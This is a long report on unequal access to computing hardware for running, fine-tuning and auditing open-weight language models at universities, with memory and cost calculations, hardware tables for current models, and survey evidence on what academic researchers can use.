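# Unequal access to the computing needed to run open-source language models across universities and research institutions

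## What it takes to run, fine-tune and audit an open model

Anyone can download the trained parameters of many large language models, but using them requires a machine with enough memory to hold them. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. A researcher whose university has a server with eight Nvidia H100s, data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can use the model the day it is downloaded, while a researcher elsewhere who has only a good desktop with a single graphics card cannot load it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Release* that the model needs at least eight H100s, even at reduced precision, and that the chips alone cost at least $200,000. A complete server costs more. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, price an eight-chip machine at about $350,000, though they are arguing for a rival product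 and have no reason to pick a low figure.

Solaiman et al. distinguish between releasing a model, which a developer does once for everybody, and access to it, which depends on the recipient's money, hardware and skill.

### Basic terms

Compute means computing power for AI work, measured in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. The chip is usually a GPU, and its memory limits the size of model it can hold. A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. It is the usual unit for allocating and pricing compute, although an hour on an old card counts the same as an hour on an H100. The compute gap is the difference in usable compute between institutions. Ahmed and Wahed were among the early authors to call it the "compute divide".

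A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training. The memory it needs depends on how many weights it has and how many bits are used to store each one. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but sometimes reduces quality. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, list quantisation among the details that can change a model's behaviour and make results hard to reproduce.

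Most models called "open-source" are open-weight models. Michaelov and his co-authors use "open-weight" for models whose developers provide the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Fully open models, such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, also come with their training data and training code. These are the exception, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined provided the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

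A fully open model takes up as much memory as an open-weight model of the same size, so it needs the same hardware, but researchers can find out more from it. To learn which training data produced a behaviour, they need access to that data, however many GPUs they have.

Researchers can use closed models only through a chat page or an API, an interface for querying a model that runs on someone else's hardware. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists four levels between fully closed and fully open. In practice the levels overlap, because many companies also sell API access to open-weight models.

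### Three tasks and their hardware

Inference is running a trained model to get outputs. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes its two phases. In the first, the machine processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. In the second, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it has to read weights from memory again for every token. It also keeps a cache of intermediate results, which grows with the length of the text. A model therefore needs enough memory to run at all, and how fast it runs depends largely on the speed of that memory.

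Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token but normally keeps all of them in memory. DeepSeek-R1 activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. This design reduces the arithmetic required but not the memory, and a lone researcher already has arithmetic capacity to spare. Yuan and Long report that DeepSeek-R1 on an eight-GPU server uses about 0.6 percent of the machine's peak arithmetic capacity, and about 0.03 percent with a single user. Somebody who buys such a server for one project pays for a lot of processing capacity that sits idle, which is the basic economic case for sharing.

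Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. The training program must hold more than the model's weights in memory. For each parameter it changes, it stores a gradient, which gives the direction of the change, and two more values for the optimiser, the procedure that applies the change. It also holds intermediate results from each layer until it has worked back through that layer. Full fine-tuning therefore takes several times the memory of inference, as *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) explains.

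A less demanding method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices beside each large one. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) gives about 2 bytes of memory per parameter for LoRA, against 16 for a common form of full fine-tuning. That is close to what inference needs. But LoRA removes only about a third of the arithmetic, and it often performs worse than full fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is more demanding because the model has to generate text while it trains. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, puts a full reinforcement learning run at around 50 gigabytes of memory for a model of only 1.7 billion parameters, whose weights would fit on almost any graphics card.

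An audit is a structured evaluation that looks for a model's risks, and the hardware it requires depends on the method. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, where the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, from white-box access, where the auditor can also inspect the weights and internal activations and fine-tune the model. A black-box audit of a hosted model requires a laptop and a budget for queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, partly because repeated querying is easy.

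White-box methods find more than black-box methods, but they need more computing. An auditor may use gradients to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards, trace a behaviour to particular parts of the network, or fine-tune the model to see whether it has a dormant harmful capability. Computing gradients takes memory to store intermediate results, as training does, and a fine-tuning test needs the same resources as any other fine-tuning. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) judged in *NNsight and NDIF* that labs with high-end GPUs could study models of up to 70 billion parameters, but that larger models were much harder to study because researchers must split them across many devices and make the experiment's code work with the split. Casper and his co-authors write largely about proprietary systems, where an auditor needs the developer's permission to look inside. Anyone can look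 inside an open-weight model if they have a machine that can load it.

### Where the compute comes from

The simplest source of computing is a workstation in the lab. The lab pays once, plus electricity, and has complete control, so the model version never changes, sensitive data stay in the building, and nobody rations computing time. Memory limits which models the workstation can run. The mainstream desktop devices in Yuan and Long's comparison hold at most 128 gigabytes, while DeepSeek-R1 needs about 400 even at four bits per parameter. Much published work uses less memory than either figure. Among language-processing conference papers that report their hardware, the median for the largest GPU memory was nearly 48 gigabytes in 2025, according to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026).

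On a campus cluster, the university pays for the machines and the staff. A researcher can load any model that fits, but others set the priorities. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) reports that Harvard's Kempner Institute has roughly 1,100 GPUs and serves its own affiliates first through a tiered system. TU Delft's model-hosting service, TULIP, runs on three GPUs, according to Ahmed, Deb and colleagues' *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (2026). These figures aren't directly comparable, since TULIP is one service and Delft has other hardware. A single campus GPU can also support substantial work with small models. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) reports that its main experiments, on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, took about 50 hours on one GPU at Georgia Tech. The researchers also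 made more than 38,000 paid API calls to proprietary models.

Governments pay for national machines, and researchers apply for an allocation of computing time for a project. The UK's AI Research Resource began with two supercomputers, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). In the United States, the ACCESS programme accepts requests ranging from small ones that are approved quickly to large ones that go through competitive review (Allen and Taufer, 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*). While the allocation lasts, users may run any model, but they must store it, load it and keep it running themselves.

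A researcher with only a desktop computer can rent GPUs from a cloud company by the hour, using grant money or credits from the company. At about $2.60 per GPU-hour, which Yuan and Long consider in line with rental rates, eight GPUs cost about $21 an hour, or roughly $100 for an afternoon's experiment and $184,000 for a year of continuous use. Price is therefore a far greater obstacle to sustained work than to a single trial, but even a trial is difficult for researchers with no budget for renting. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which 85 percent of academic AI researchers reported having no such budget. Researchers who pay with money can choose the model and inspect its internals. Credits are more restrictive because holders can spend them only on one vendor's platform, as Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) point out in *Open Science, Closed Models*.

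Finally, a researcher can use a model that someone else hosts. The host buys and runs the hardware, and the user pays by the token or, on some publicly funded services, pays nothing. Many APIs return only text, and some also return the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research service, also gives users access to a model's internal values. Users write an experiment on their own computers and send it to NDIF as a graph of operations. The service runs the experiment inside a large model that many users share and returns the internal values they asked for. Researchers without a GPU can therefore get much of what white-box access provides, but only for the models that the service has chosen to load.

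More control generally means more work for somebody. In summarising a workshop with over 80 participants, mostly from Dutch institutions, Ahmed and her co-authors found this tension throughout. Blablador, a hosting service in Germany's Helmholtz Association, began largely as one person's effort. It now has a team of four and is hiring.

### Three gaps under one name

The best-known comparison of computing access is between companies and universities. Companies produced more than 90 percent of the notable models tracked for 2025 by Stanford's AI Index, as cited in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026). That figure covers building models, the most expensive activity. Among the papers examined in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), those on pre-training (the first, large-scale training of a model) reported significantly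 more GPUs than those on later training or inference. A university that is far behind in pre-training can still have enough computing to run models built elsewhere.

Computing resources also vary among universities. Allen and Taufer compared 146 American universities in the top research category. In states that qualify for a federal programme to build up research capacity, the median university spent $6.1 million on computing research in 2024, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere. Research spending is only a rough guide to a university's access to GPUs, but shared machines have not equalised access either. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at universities in the top category used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on the national resources that Allen and Taufer examined. A larger national machine could narrow the gap between universities and companies without narrowing the gap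 among universities.

The evidence comparing rich and poor countries is more about reliance on proprietary models than about access to hardware. Trišović and Sivaloganathan analysed 104,226 papers that cite AI models. Among papers that used or built on a model and whose authors all worked in the Global South (excluding China), the share relying on a model available only through a proprietary API rose from 0.4 percent in 2018–2022 to 10 percent in 2023–2025. That was the highest share of any group, compared with 3 percent for China. A lack of local compute could explain this pattern, but so could a preference for closed models.

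### The dispute and the evidence

Some argue that a lack of compute holds back academic research on open models, because researchers who lack the hardware to run better open models study small ones, or closed ones through an API. Others argue that skilled people, good data and time free from administrative work are scarcer than GPUs, so more hardware alone would change little.

The minimum hardware a model needs can be calculated from its size, but that doesn't show who owns such hardware. Surveys can show what computing researchers have and what work they gave up because they lacked more, though the answers depend on who replies and what they hope to gain. Counts of GPUs and spending avoid that problem, but a GPU on campus may not be available to a doctoral student who needs it next week.

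Publication records cover tens of thousands of papers and can show whether compute and output are correlated, but they cannot easily show which causes which, and they leave out every study that nobody could attempt. Replications show what a piece of work costs when somebody else repeats it. Evaluations of national programmes come closest to testing a remedy, provided that they compare applicants who won allocations with similar applicants who got nothing. Case reports from universities, usually written by the people who built the service, describe staffing and breakdowns in detail that large datasets miss. The published terms of company credit schemes show what the companies offer, but it is harder to establish how much of it researchers use.

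## Calculations of the hardware that current open models need

A simple formula gives the memory that a model's weights occupy:

memory for weights (GB) = parameters (billions) × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The memory needed to store a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits per parameter and divided by 8. Most developers train at 16 bits, so the weights take 2 GB per billion parameters. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters and takes 54 GB at 16 bits, 27 GB at 8 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. The 16-bit version needs a data-centre GPU such as the 80 GB H100, while the 4-bit version fits on a gaming card with 24 GB.

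These figures are minimums, because some parts of a quantised model usually stay at higher precision, the serving software reserves a little memory, and the model also needs working memory.

### Working memory

During inference, most working memory holds a cache of intermediate results, which avoids processing the whole text again at each step. In a standard design, the cache takes 2 × layers × heads × head size × bytes per number for each token. The factor of 2 covers the two vectors stored in every layer, a key and a value.

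In Qwen3.8-27B, 16 of the 64 layers keep a cache of this kind, each with 4 key-value heads of size 256. At 2 bytes per number, the cache takes up 65,536 bytes per token. The model accepts up to 262,144 tokens, roughly the length of two novels, and the cache for an input that long is about 17 GB. Adding the 54 GB of weights brings the total to 71 GB, which just fits on a single H100 for one user.

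Users share the weights, but each needs a separate cache. Ten users with 30,000-token conversations open add about 20 GB of memory in total.

The other 48 layers of Qwen3.8-27B keep a state of fixed size, however long the text. If all 64 layers cached every token, the cache for a full-length input would take 69 GB, more than the weights. Kimi K3, a much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a similar mix of layers, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says this mix makes a context of a million tokens practical. (vLLM is open-source software for running models on servers.) In models built this way, the weights usually take up most of the memory.

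### Why a mixture-of-experts model still needs all its memory

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of each layer into separate blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the router picks 16 of 896 experts, and the model activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the model card. The amount of arithmetic per token grows with the number of active parameters, so Kimi K3 needs only about four times as much as Qwen3.8-27B, although it has about a hundred times as many parameters.

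The memory doesn't shrink in the same way because the router selects experts separately for each token in each layer, and nobody can predict which ones an answer will use. If the router selected experts evenly, a 250-token passage would use about 99 percent of the experts in a layer.

People who can wait for answers can manage with less GPU memory. Since each token needs only a few experts, a program can keep most of them in a computer's ordinary memory, which is far cheaper, and fetch them as required. For a model with 40 billion active parameters at 4 bits, the computer has to read about 20 GB for every token, so a desktop that reads 100 GB a second (a generous figure) produces at most five tokens a second. At that speed, an answer of 2,000 tokens takes nearly seven minutes, which is tolerable for someone who wants to read a few answers but far too slow for an experiment with 50,000 prompts.

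### Matching models to machines

The table applies the formula to five open-weight models that were current in late 2026. The last column gives the smallest common configuration that holds the 4-bit weights with some memory to spare.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | 16 bits (GB) | 8 bits (GB) | 4 bits (GB) | Smallest common machine at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 54 | 27 | 13.5 | One 24 GB card |
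| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 | 568 | 284 | 142 | Two 80 GB GPUs |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 | 1,488 | 744 | 372 | Eight 80 GB GPUs |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | Eight 80 GB GPUs, or four B200s |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 5,600 | 2,800 | 1,400 (1,561 as released) | Eight B300s |

The size of DeepSeek V4 Flash comes from 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese article on the summer report from Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models. Two 80 GB GPUs can hold the model at 4 bits with 18 GB left for the cache, and four can hold it at 8 bits with 36 GB left.

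GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the first model on the list that does not fit on a server with four 80 GB GPUs. The GPUs have 320 GB in total, while the model's weights take 372 GB at 4 bits per parameter, based on the headline count of 744 billion parameters. Fitting the weights would require less than 3.5 bits per parameter, and even then there would be no memory left for running the model. The shortfall is actually slightly larger, because the released files contain 753 billion parameters according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, which brings the weights to 377 GB.

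Eight 80 GB GPUs have 640 GB of memory in total, which comfortably holds the 4-bit version but not the 8-bit one. JANGQ-AI's *GLM-5.3-FP8* lists about 756 GB for an 8-bit copy of GLM-5.3, the successor, which shares the same base model. That copy fits on a server with eight 141 GB H200s, which have 1,128 GB in total.

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, activates 52 billion of its trillion parameters for each task. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the company also released a quantised version that runs on four B200s or four B300s, Nvidia's newer chips. Four B200s have 768 GB of memory in total, so that version must use at most about 6 bits per parameter. Whether four GPUs are enough therefore depends on how new they are.

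### Kimi K3: the minimum and the recommended set-up

The formula gives 1,400 GB for Kimi K3 at 4 bits, but the files took up 1,560.94 GB when the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded them. Part of the difference comes from Kimi K3's 4-bit format, in which each group of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scaling factor. This raises the real figure to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1,490 GB. The rest comes from the parts that Moonshot left unquantised. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists these parts, which include the attention layers, the shared experts that every token passes through, the output layer and the vision encoder.

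That extra 160 GB makes the model too large for a server of eight B200s. Spheron, another cloud company, points out that the model needs about 25 GB more than the server's 1,536 GB, so it won't load. GPUs generally come in servers of eight, so the next step up is sixteen GPUs.

vLLM's developers put the minimum at one server with eight B300s, or eight of AMD's MI355X, and say that the model "can barely fit" on the Nvidia version. By simple subtraction it leaves more than 740 GB free, which doesn't sound tight. Presumably they have in mind a service with many long conversations open at once, each with its own cache. Their deployment guide, vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), sets the floor at eight GB300s and advises several servers for real production traffic. It also has a command for spreading the model over two servers of eight H200s, which need a fast InfiniBand link between them. Hyperstack managed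 with H100s, which are older still, but it took 32 of them in four servers, at $64 an hour.

In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommends "supernode configurations with 64 or more accelerators" for efficiency, which is eight times vLLM's minimum. Spreading the experts over many closely linked chips leaves only a few on each chip and lets it process tokens from many users together, which lowers the cost per token. This suits a company with thousands of customers, but a research group that wants to run its own experiments can plan for eight B300s and accept a higher cost per token.

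The hardware needed to run Kimi models has increased over a year. Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter predecessor of Kimi K3, runs at 4 bits on eight H200s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide for users of a Bulgarian supercomputer, explains how to serve an earlier version on a single eight-H200 server. The same users would need two such servers for Kimi K3.

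### What quantisation costs in quality

Nearly all of these fits depend on 4-bit weights, so it matters how much worse a model becomes when its parameters are rounded. *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (Kurtic, Marques and colleagues, 2024) is the largest public test, though a little old. It reports more than 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with no loss from an 8-bit floating-point format and a loss of 1 to 3 percent from 8-bit integers. Models with 4-bit weights did about as well as those with 8-bit integers. Llama 3.1 models don't use a mixture of experts or reason at length before they answer, and it isn't obvious that the results carry over to models that do either, since small errors have more chances to add up in a 20,000-token chain of reasoning.

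Evidence on the quality of quantised copies of current models comes mostly from the people who upload them, and it varies a lot. FriendliAI's *RFI8 Activation-Aware Quant* describes an 8-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B as "nearly indistinguishable" in quality from the original when the activations stay at 16 bits. The copy's default mode also rounds the activations, which makes it faster but lowers its quality somewhat. Another uploader on FriendliAI checked only that a different copy gives coherent and correct answers, and warns that nobody has compared it with the original on a benchmark. Readers can easily overlook missing comparisons because uploaders often paste in the original model card, including scores that Qwen measured on the 16-bit weights. At least one uploader on FriendliAI warns of this above the pasted card.

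The way a model is quantised also affects which tasks it gets worse at. *GLM 5.3 W4AFP8*, a 4-bit version of GLM-5.3, was tuned on records of coding agents at work instead of the usual general web text, which should protect its performance at coding. It may not protect the model's handling of Yoruba, so a linguist studying that would be wise to test this version first.

Kimi K3 avoids this problem in one respect. Moonshot trained it with 4-bit rounding from the fine-tuning stage onward, so the model could adapt to it, and released the 4-bit weights as the standard version. Users therefore don't have to wonder how much worse their copy is than the standard one.

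### Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model

Full fine-tuning commonly takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the optimiser's two values. Qwen3.8-27B therefore needs 432 GB, eight times what inference needs, before counting activations (the intermediate results that the program keeps for each layer). Six 80 GB GPUs would hold this with little to spare, so in practice fine-tuning the model requires a full server of eight.

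LoRA needs much less memory because the matrices it trains are small. One of the large matrices in Qwen3.8-27B measures 5,120 by 17,408 and has 89 million parameters. LoRA at rank 16, a common setting, adds two thin matrices alongside it, 5,120 by 16 and 16 by 17,408. Together they have about 360,000 parameters, or 0.4 percent of the number in the large matrix. Adding such a pair to each of the three matrices of that size in all 64 layers gives 69 million trainable parameters, which take 1.1 GB at 16 bytes each.

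QLoRA reduces memory use further by storing the frozen weights at 4 bits. For each calculation, the program converts the weights it needs back to 16 bits, uses them and discards the converted copy. The adapters stay at higher precision.

| Method | Frozen or trained weights (GB) | Gradients, optimiser and adapters (GB) | Total before activations (GB) | Practical hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 54 | 378 | 432 | Eight 80 GB GPUs |
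| LoRA, rank 16 | 54 | about 1 | about 55 | One 80 GB GPU |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 13.5 | about 1 | about 15 | One 48 GB GPU |

The memory needed for activations depends on the length of the training texts. If the program keeps only one vector per layer for each token and recalculates the rest (a standard technique that requires extra arithmetic), a text of 8,192 tokens takes about 5 GB. The model's scores for each of the 248,320 entries in its vocabulary can take another 8 GB, unless the program processes them in pieces. As a result, LoRA fills most of an 80 GB GPU, and QLoRA fits more easily on a 48 GB card than on a 24 GB one, where it works only with short texts.

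Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues introduced the method in *QLoRA* (2023). They used it to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB GPU and reported that it matched 16-bit fine-tuning on the tasks they tried. On other tasks, it may still fall short of full fine-tuning, as LoRA usually does.

Even with these savings, the larger models need several GPUs. Full fine-tuning of GLM-5.2 would take about 11.9 terabytes of memory before activations, or 149 GPUs of 80 GB. QLoRA would reduce this to somewhat more than 372 GB, which would fit on one eight-GPU server. In principle, a researcher could instead pay a hosting company to fine-tune the model, but not every host offers this. SiliconFlow's *GLM-5.3* lists both fine-tuning and LoRA as unsupported for that model.

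### API, rented server or owned server

Suppose a research group wants to run 50,000 prompts through GLM-5.3, each with 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens (including the model's reasoning). The job totals 50 million input tokens and 100 million output tokens.

The job costs $510 through SiliconFlow's API, which charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. The same job costs $1,650 with Kimi K3 at Moonshot's prices of $3 and $15.

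The cost of running a job on a rented server depends almost entirely on the server's speed. At $2.60 per GPU-hour, $510 pays for about 24 hours on eight GPUs. To write 100 million tokens in that time, the server must produce more than 1,100 tokens a second, which it won't come near if it answers one prompt at a time. vLLM's developers measured 118 tokens a second for a single user of Kimi K3 without special acceleration, on sixteen of Nvidia's newest GPUs. At that speed, the job would take almost ten days. A server that handles hundreds of prompts together can produce more tokens a second because it reads the weights once for all of them. If it reaches 2,000 tokens a second, which is plausible but not guaranteed for a well-configured server, the job takes 14 hours and costs about $290. At 500 tokens a second, it costs over $1,150.

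For a single job of this kind, the API and the rented server cost about the same, and the API needs no setup. The comparison is slightly inexact because SiliconFlow serves the model at 8 bits, while eight 80 GB GPUs can hold only the 4-bit version. Researchers can't use an ordinary API to work on the model's internals.

Owning a server makes financial sense only with steady use. Yuan and Long's figure of $350,000 for an eight-GPU server comes to $87,500 a year over four years. If the server draws 10 kilowatts and electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, each hour of use adds $1.50. Owning becomes cheaper than renting when the hours of use per year exceed the fixed annual cost divided by the difference between the hourly rent and the hourly running cost. The table shows this threshold at two rental prices, since Hyperstack's rate of $64 an hour for 32 H100s is only $2 per GPU-hour. It also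 shows the effect of adding an assumed but reasonable $60,000 a year for part of a system administrator's time.

| Fixed cost per year | Rent at $2.60 per GPU-hour | Rent at $2.00 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Server only, $87,500 | 4,530 hours (52% of the year) | 6,030 hours (69%) |
| Server and staff, $147,500 | 7,640 hours (87%) | Renting is always cheaper |

A group would therefore have to keep the server busy for at least half of all hours, including nights and holidays, for four years. Few labs have that much work for it, though a department or a university might. If the server's useful life is three years instead of four, the lowest figure rises from 52 to 69 percent. But owning may be cheap for a lab whose university pays for the electricity and staff.

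Before staff costs, owning a server that reaches 2,000 tokens a second is cheaper than using the API if the group runs about 180 jobs of the size described every year, or one every two days, for all four years. At 500 tokens a second, owning the server is never cheaper than using the API.

API prices change quickly, and they sometimes rise. Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4 fell about 60-fold over 45 months, which is a good reason not to tie up money in hardware. But on 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla counts as the first list-price rise for an open model. A group that relies on an API has to budget for the risk of such increases, unlike a group that owns its server.

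Small models are much cheaper to run in any of these ways. A single H100 is enough to run Qwen3.8-27B at full precision, and $510, the price of a day on eight GPUs, would rent one for more than a week.

### Are small models enough?

Most researchers could do without much of the hardware in the calculations above if a model that runs on a single GPU is good enough. The best argument that one is good enough is how capable small models have become. Qwen's own tests compare Qwen3.8-27B with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic released earlier in 2026. The small model scored 73.0 against 78.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and 89.2 against 91.3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It scored higher than Opus on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, but Qwen had corrected some of the tasks for its own runs and used Anthropic's published figure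 for Opus. It was well behind on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, scoring 30.8 against 40.0. Small models commonly lag further behind on tests of knowledge because they have less room to store facts.

Models of the same size have also improved quickly. On DeepSWE, another software engineering test, the previous 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 13.3 and the new one scored 42.2. A researcher who bought one GPU for the old model could run the new one without buying more hardware.

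People who think small models suffice also cite download counts. Among Hugging Face models that declare their size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads, and those above 100 billion account for about 1 percent, according to theCUBE Research. In 2026, models above 70 billion parameters accounted for 3 percent of downloads.

The download figures show that small models do a great deal of routine work, but not whether a small model is enough for research on current ones. Hugging Face counts any web request for a model's files as a download, which Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls "a very noisy metric". An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company can download Kimi K3 once and serve it to thousands of people. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution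 as a Signal About Compute Markets* similarly argues that spending on compute need not follow downloads. The most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, doesn't write text. It turns sentences into lists of numbers for search and comparison, and it was downloaded 1.55 billion times in the first seven months of 2026, probably by programs rather than people. None of the 25 most downloaded models came out in 2026, and 13 date from 2022.

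The best open models, the ones that keep up with closed models, are large. Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones agree fairly well. Mozilla puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and the research group Epoch AI puts it at 4 months. Hugging Face's autumn report, which 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) summarises in Chinese, gives two to five months. The gap varies widely between fields. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69 percent of the tasks, compared with 74 percent for the leading model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent, and most of the other open models scored below 10 percent.

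A researcher with one GPU is further behind than these estimates suggest. Mozilla used an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare the best models that each level of hardware can run. The best model for one server was 10 points below the top of the index, and the best for one GPU was 23 points below. Whether this gap matters depends on the research question, particularly on whether findings about small models hold for large ones.

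The largest open models have also been much too large for a small server for some time. In each of the first seven months of 2026, the largest open model from a Chinese lab had at least 754 billion parameters, by Hugging Face's count, and so needed at least 377 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter.

Some of the best open models still fit on a single machine, and size and quality are only loosely related. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3 a score of 60 on its index, level with Kimi K3, which has almost four times as many parameters. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer coding test, Mistral Large 4 scored 41 percent, GLM-5.3 40 percent and Kimi K3 21 percent. GLM-5.3 and Mistral Large 4 both fit at 4 bits on one server with eight 80 GB GPUs, a type that has been on sale for years. The barrier is the step from a few GPUs to a full server, which costs about $350,000.

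Those who can wait a few months may need less hardware than that. Four 80 GB GPUs cannot hold GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. But Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3 Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model that the cloud company Vultr describes as better than GLM-5.2. At 4 bits, it takes up 160 GB, half the memory of those four GPUs.

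## Surveys of what researchers have and what holds them back

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at one time in the spring of 2024. The team, based at Brown University, surveyed researchers for three weeks that April, recruiting them by word of mouth, on Twitter and in Slack channels shared by several universities. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions answered, about 60 percent of them doctoral students. The sample is small, and researchers frustrated with their cluster may have been more likely to respond. Still, Allen and Taufer were relying on the survey in November 2026, and few others could replace it.

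Respondents to the questionnaire reported what they could use for one experiment or project, and for how long. Typically, they could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The most popular cards were the RTX 3090 (24 GB of memory), the A6000 (48 GB) and the A100 (80 GB), so the total memory of four GPUs could range from 96 GB to 320 GB. Four RTX 3090s can hold Qwen3.8-27B at 16 bits, and four A6000s can hold DeepSeek V4 Flash at 4 bits, but even four A100s cannot hold GLM-5.2.

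Having more machines on campus didn't always help. In the survey, 41 percent said their cluster could not run one job across several machines. One respondent, whose machines were not connected to each other, called this "a bummer" for models above 7 billion parameters. Another sometimes waited two or three days for a GPU.

The figure of 85 percent of academics without a cloud budget also comes from this survey. Khandelwal and colleagues point to the price of cloud computing. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The comparison overstates the advantage of buying because it assumes constant use and leaves out electricity and staff.

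Two-thirds of respondents rated their access to GPUs at 3 or lower on a scale of 5. A 3 meant "I can run many but not all experiments that I wish to", so the two-thirds include people who were managing reasonably well. Most respondents used their GPUs for fine-tuning, inference and training small models, and 17 percent had pre-trained a model of under a billion parameters. Access varied widely between institutions. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop with four RTX 3090s, while a respondent in Switzerland was looking forward to a national pool of 10,000 H100s.

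### Pre-training on academic hardware

Khandelwal and his co-authors also tested the common assumption that academics cannot pre-train models. They timed a few training steps for nearly 3,000 combinations of model, GPUs and software settings, then estimated how long it would take to repeat each model's original training run. The tests took only about 2,000 GPU-hours in all. The table gives the shortest estimated training times for four models from the fully open Pythia family.

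| Days to pre-train | Four RTX 3090s | Four A6000s | Four A100s | Four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Pythia-1B | 77 | 40 | 18 | 8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 485 | 150 | 71 | 31 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,769 | 819 | 170 | 69 |

Training Pythia-1B originally took 64 GPUs three days, or 192 GPU-days. Four A100s can train it in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, with the best settings, but need 41 days with the standard ones. Saving those 23 days depends on knowing which speed-up and memory-saving techniques to combine, so a group with a good engineer can do with four GPUs what would otherwise take about nine. Skill can therefore replace compute to some extent, which matters for the dispute over which is scarcer.

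The results are only partly encouraging. Most respondents could keep four GPUs for days at a time, but less than the 18 days that training Pythia-1B takes. The 18-day figure also assumes a single run that succeeds the first time, on a modest amount of data. OLMo-1B, a model of the same size, was trained on ten times as many tokens, which at the same speed would take four A100s about six months.

### Talent and data ahead of compute

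A larger survey suggests that most AI researchers have more pressing problems than GPUs. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, ran it mainly in June 2022, and Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Resource Democratization*. CSET listed 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, and added 3,894 industry researchers found through LinkedIn. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, a response rate below 2 percent if everyone listed was invited. CSET collected another 47 responses through its own networks but left them out of the analysis. Adding them does not change the core results, according to CSET's online archive of the survey, *Compute Survey 2022*.

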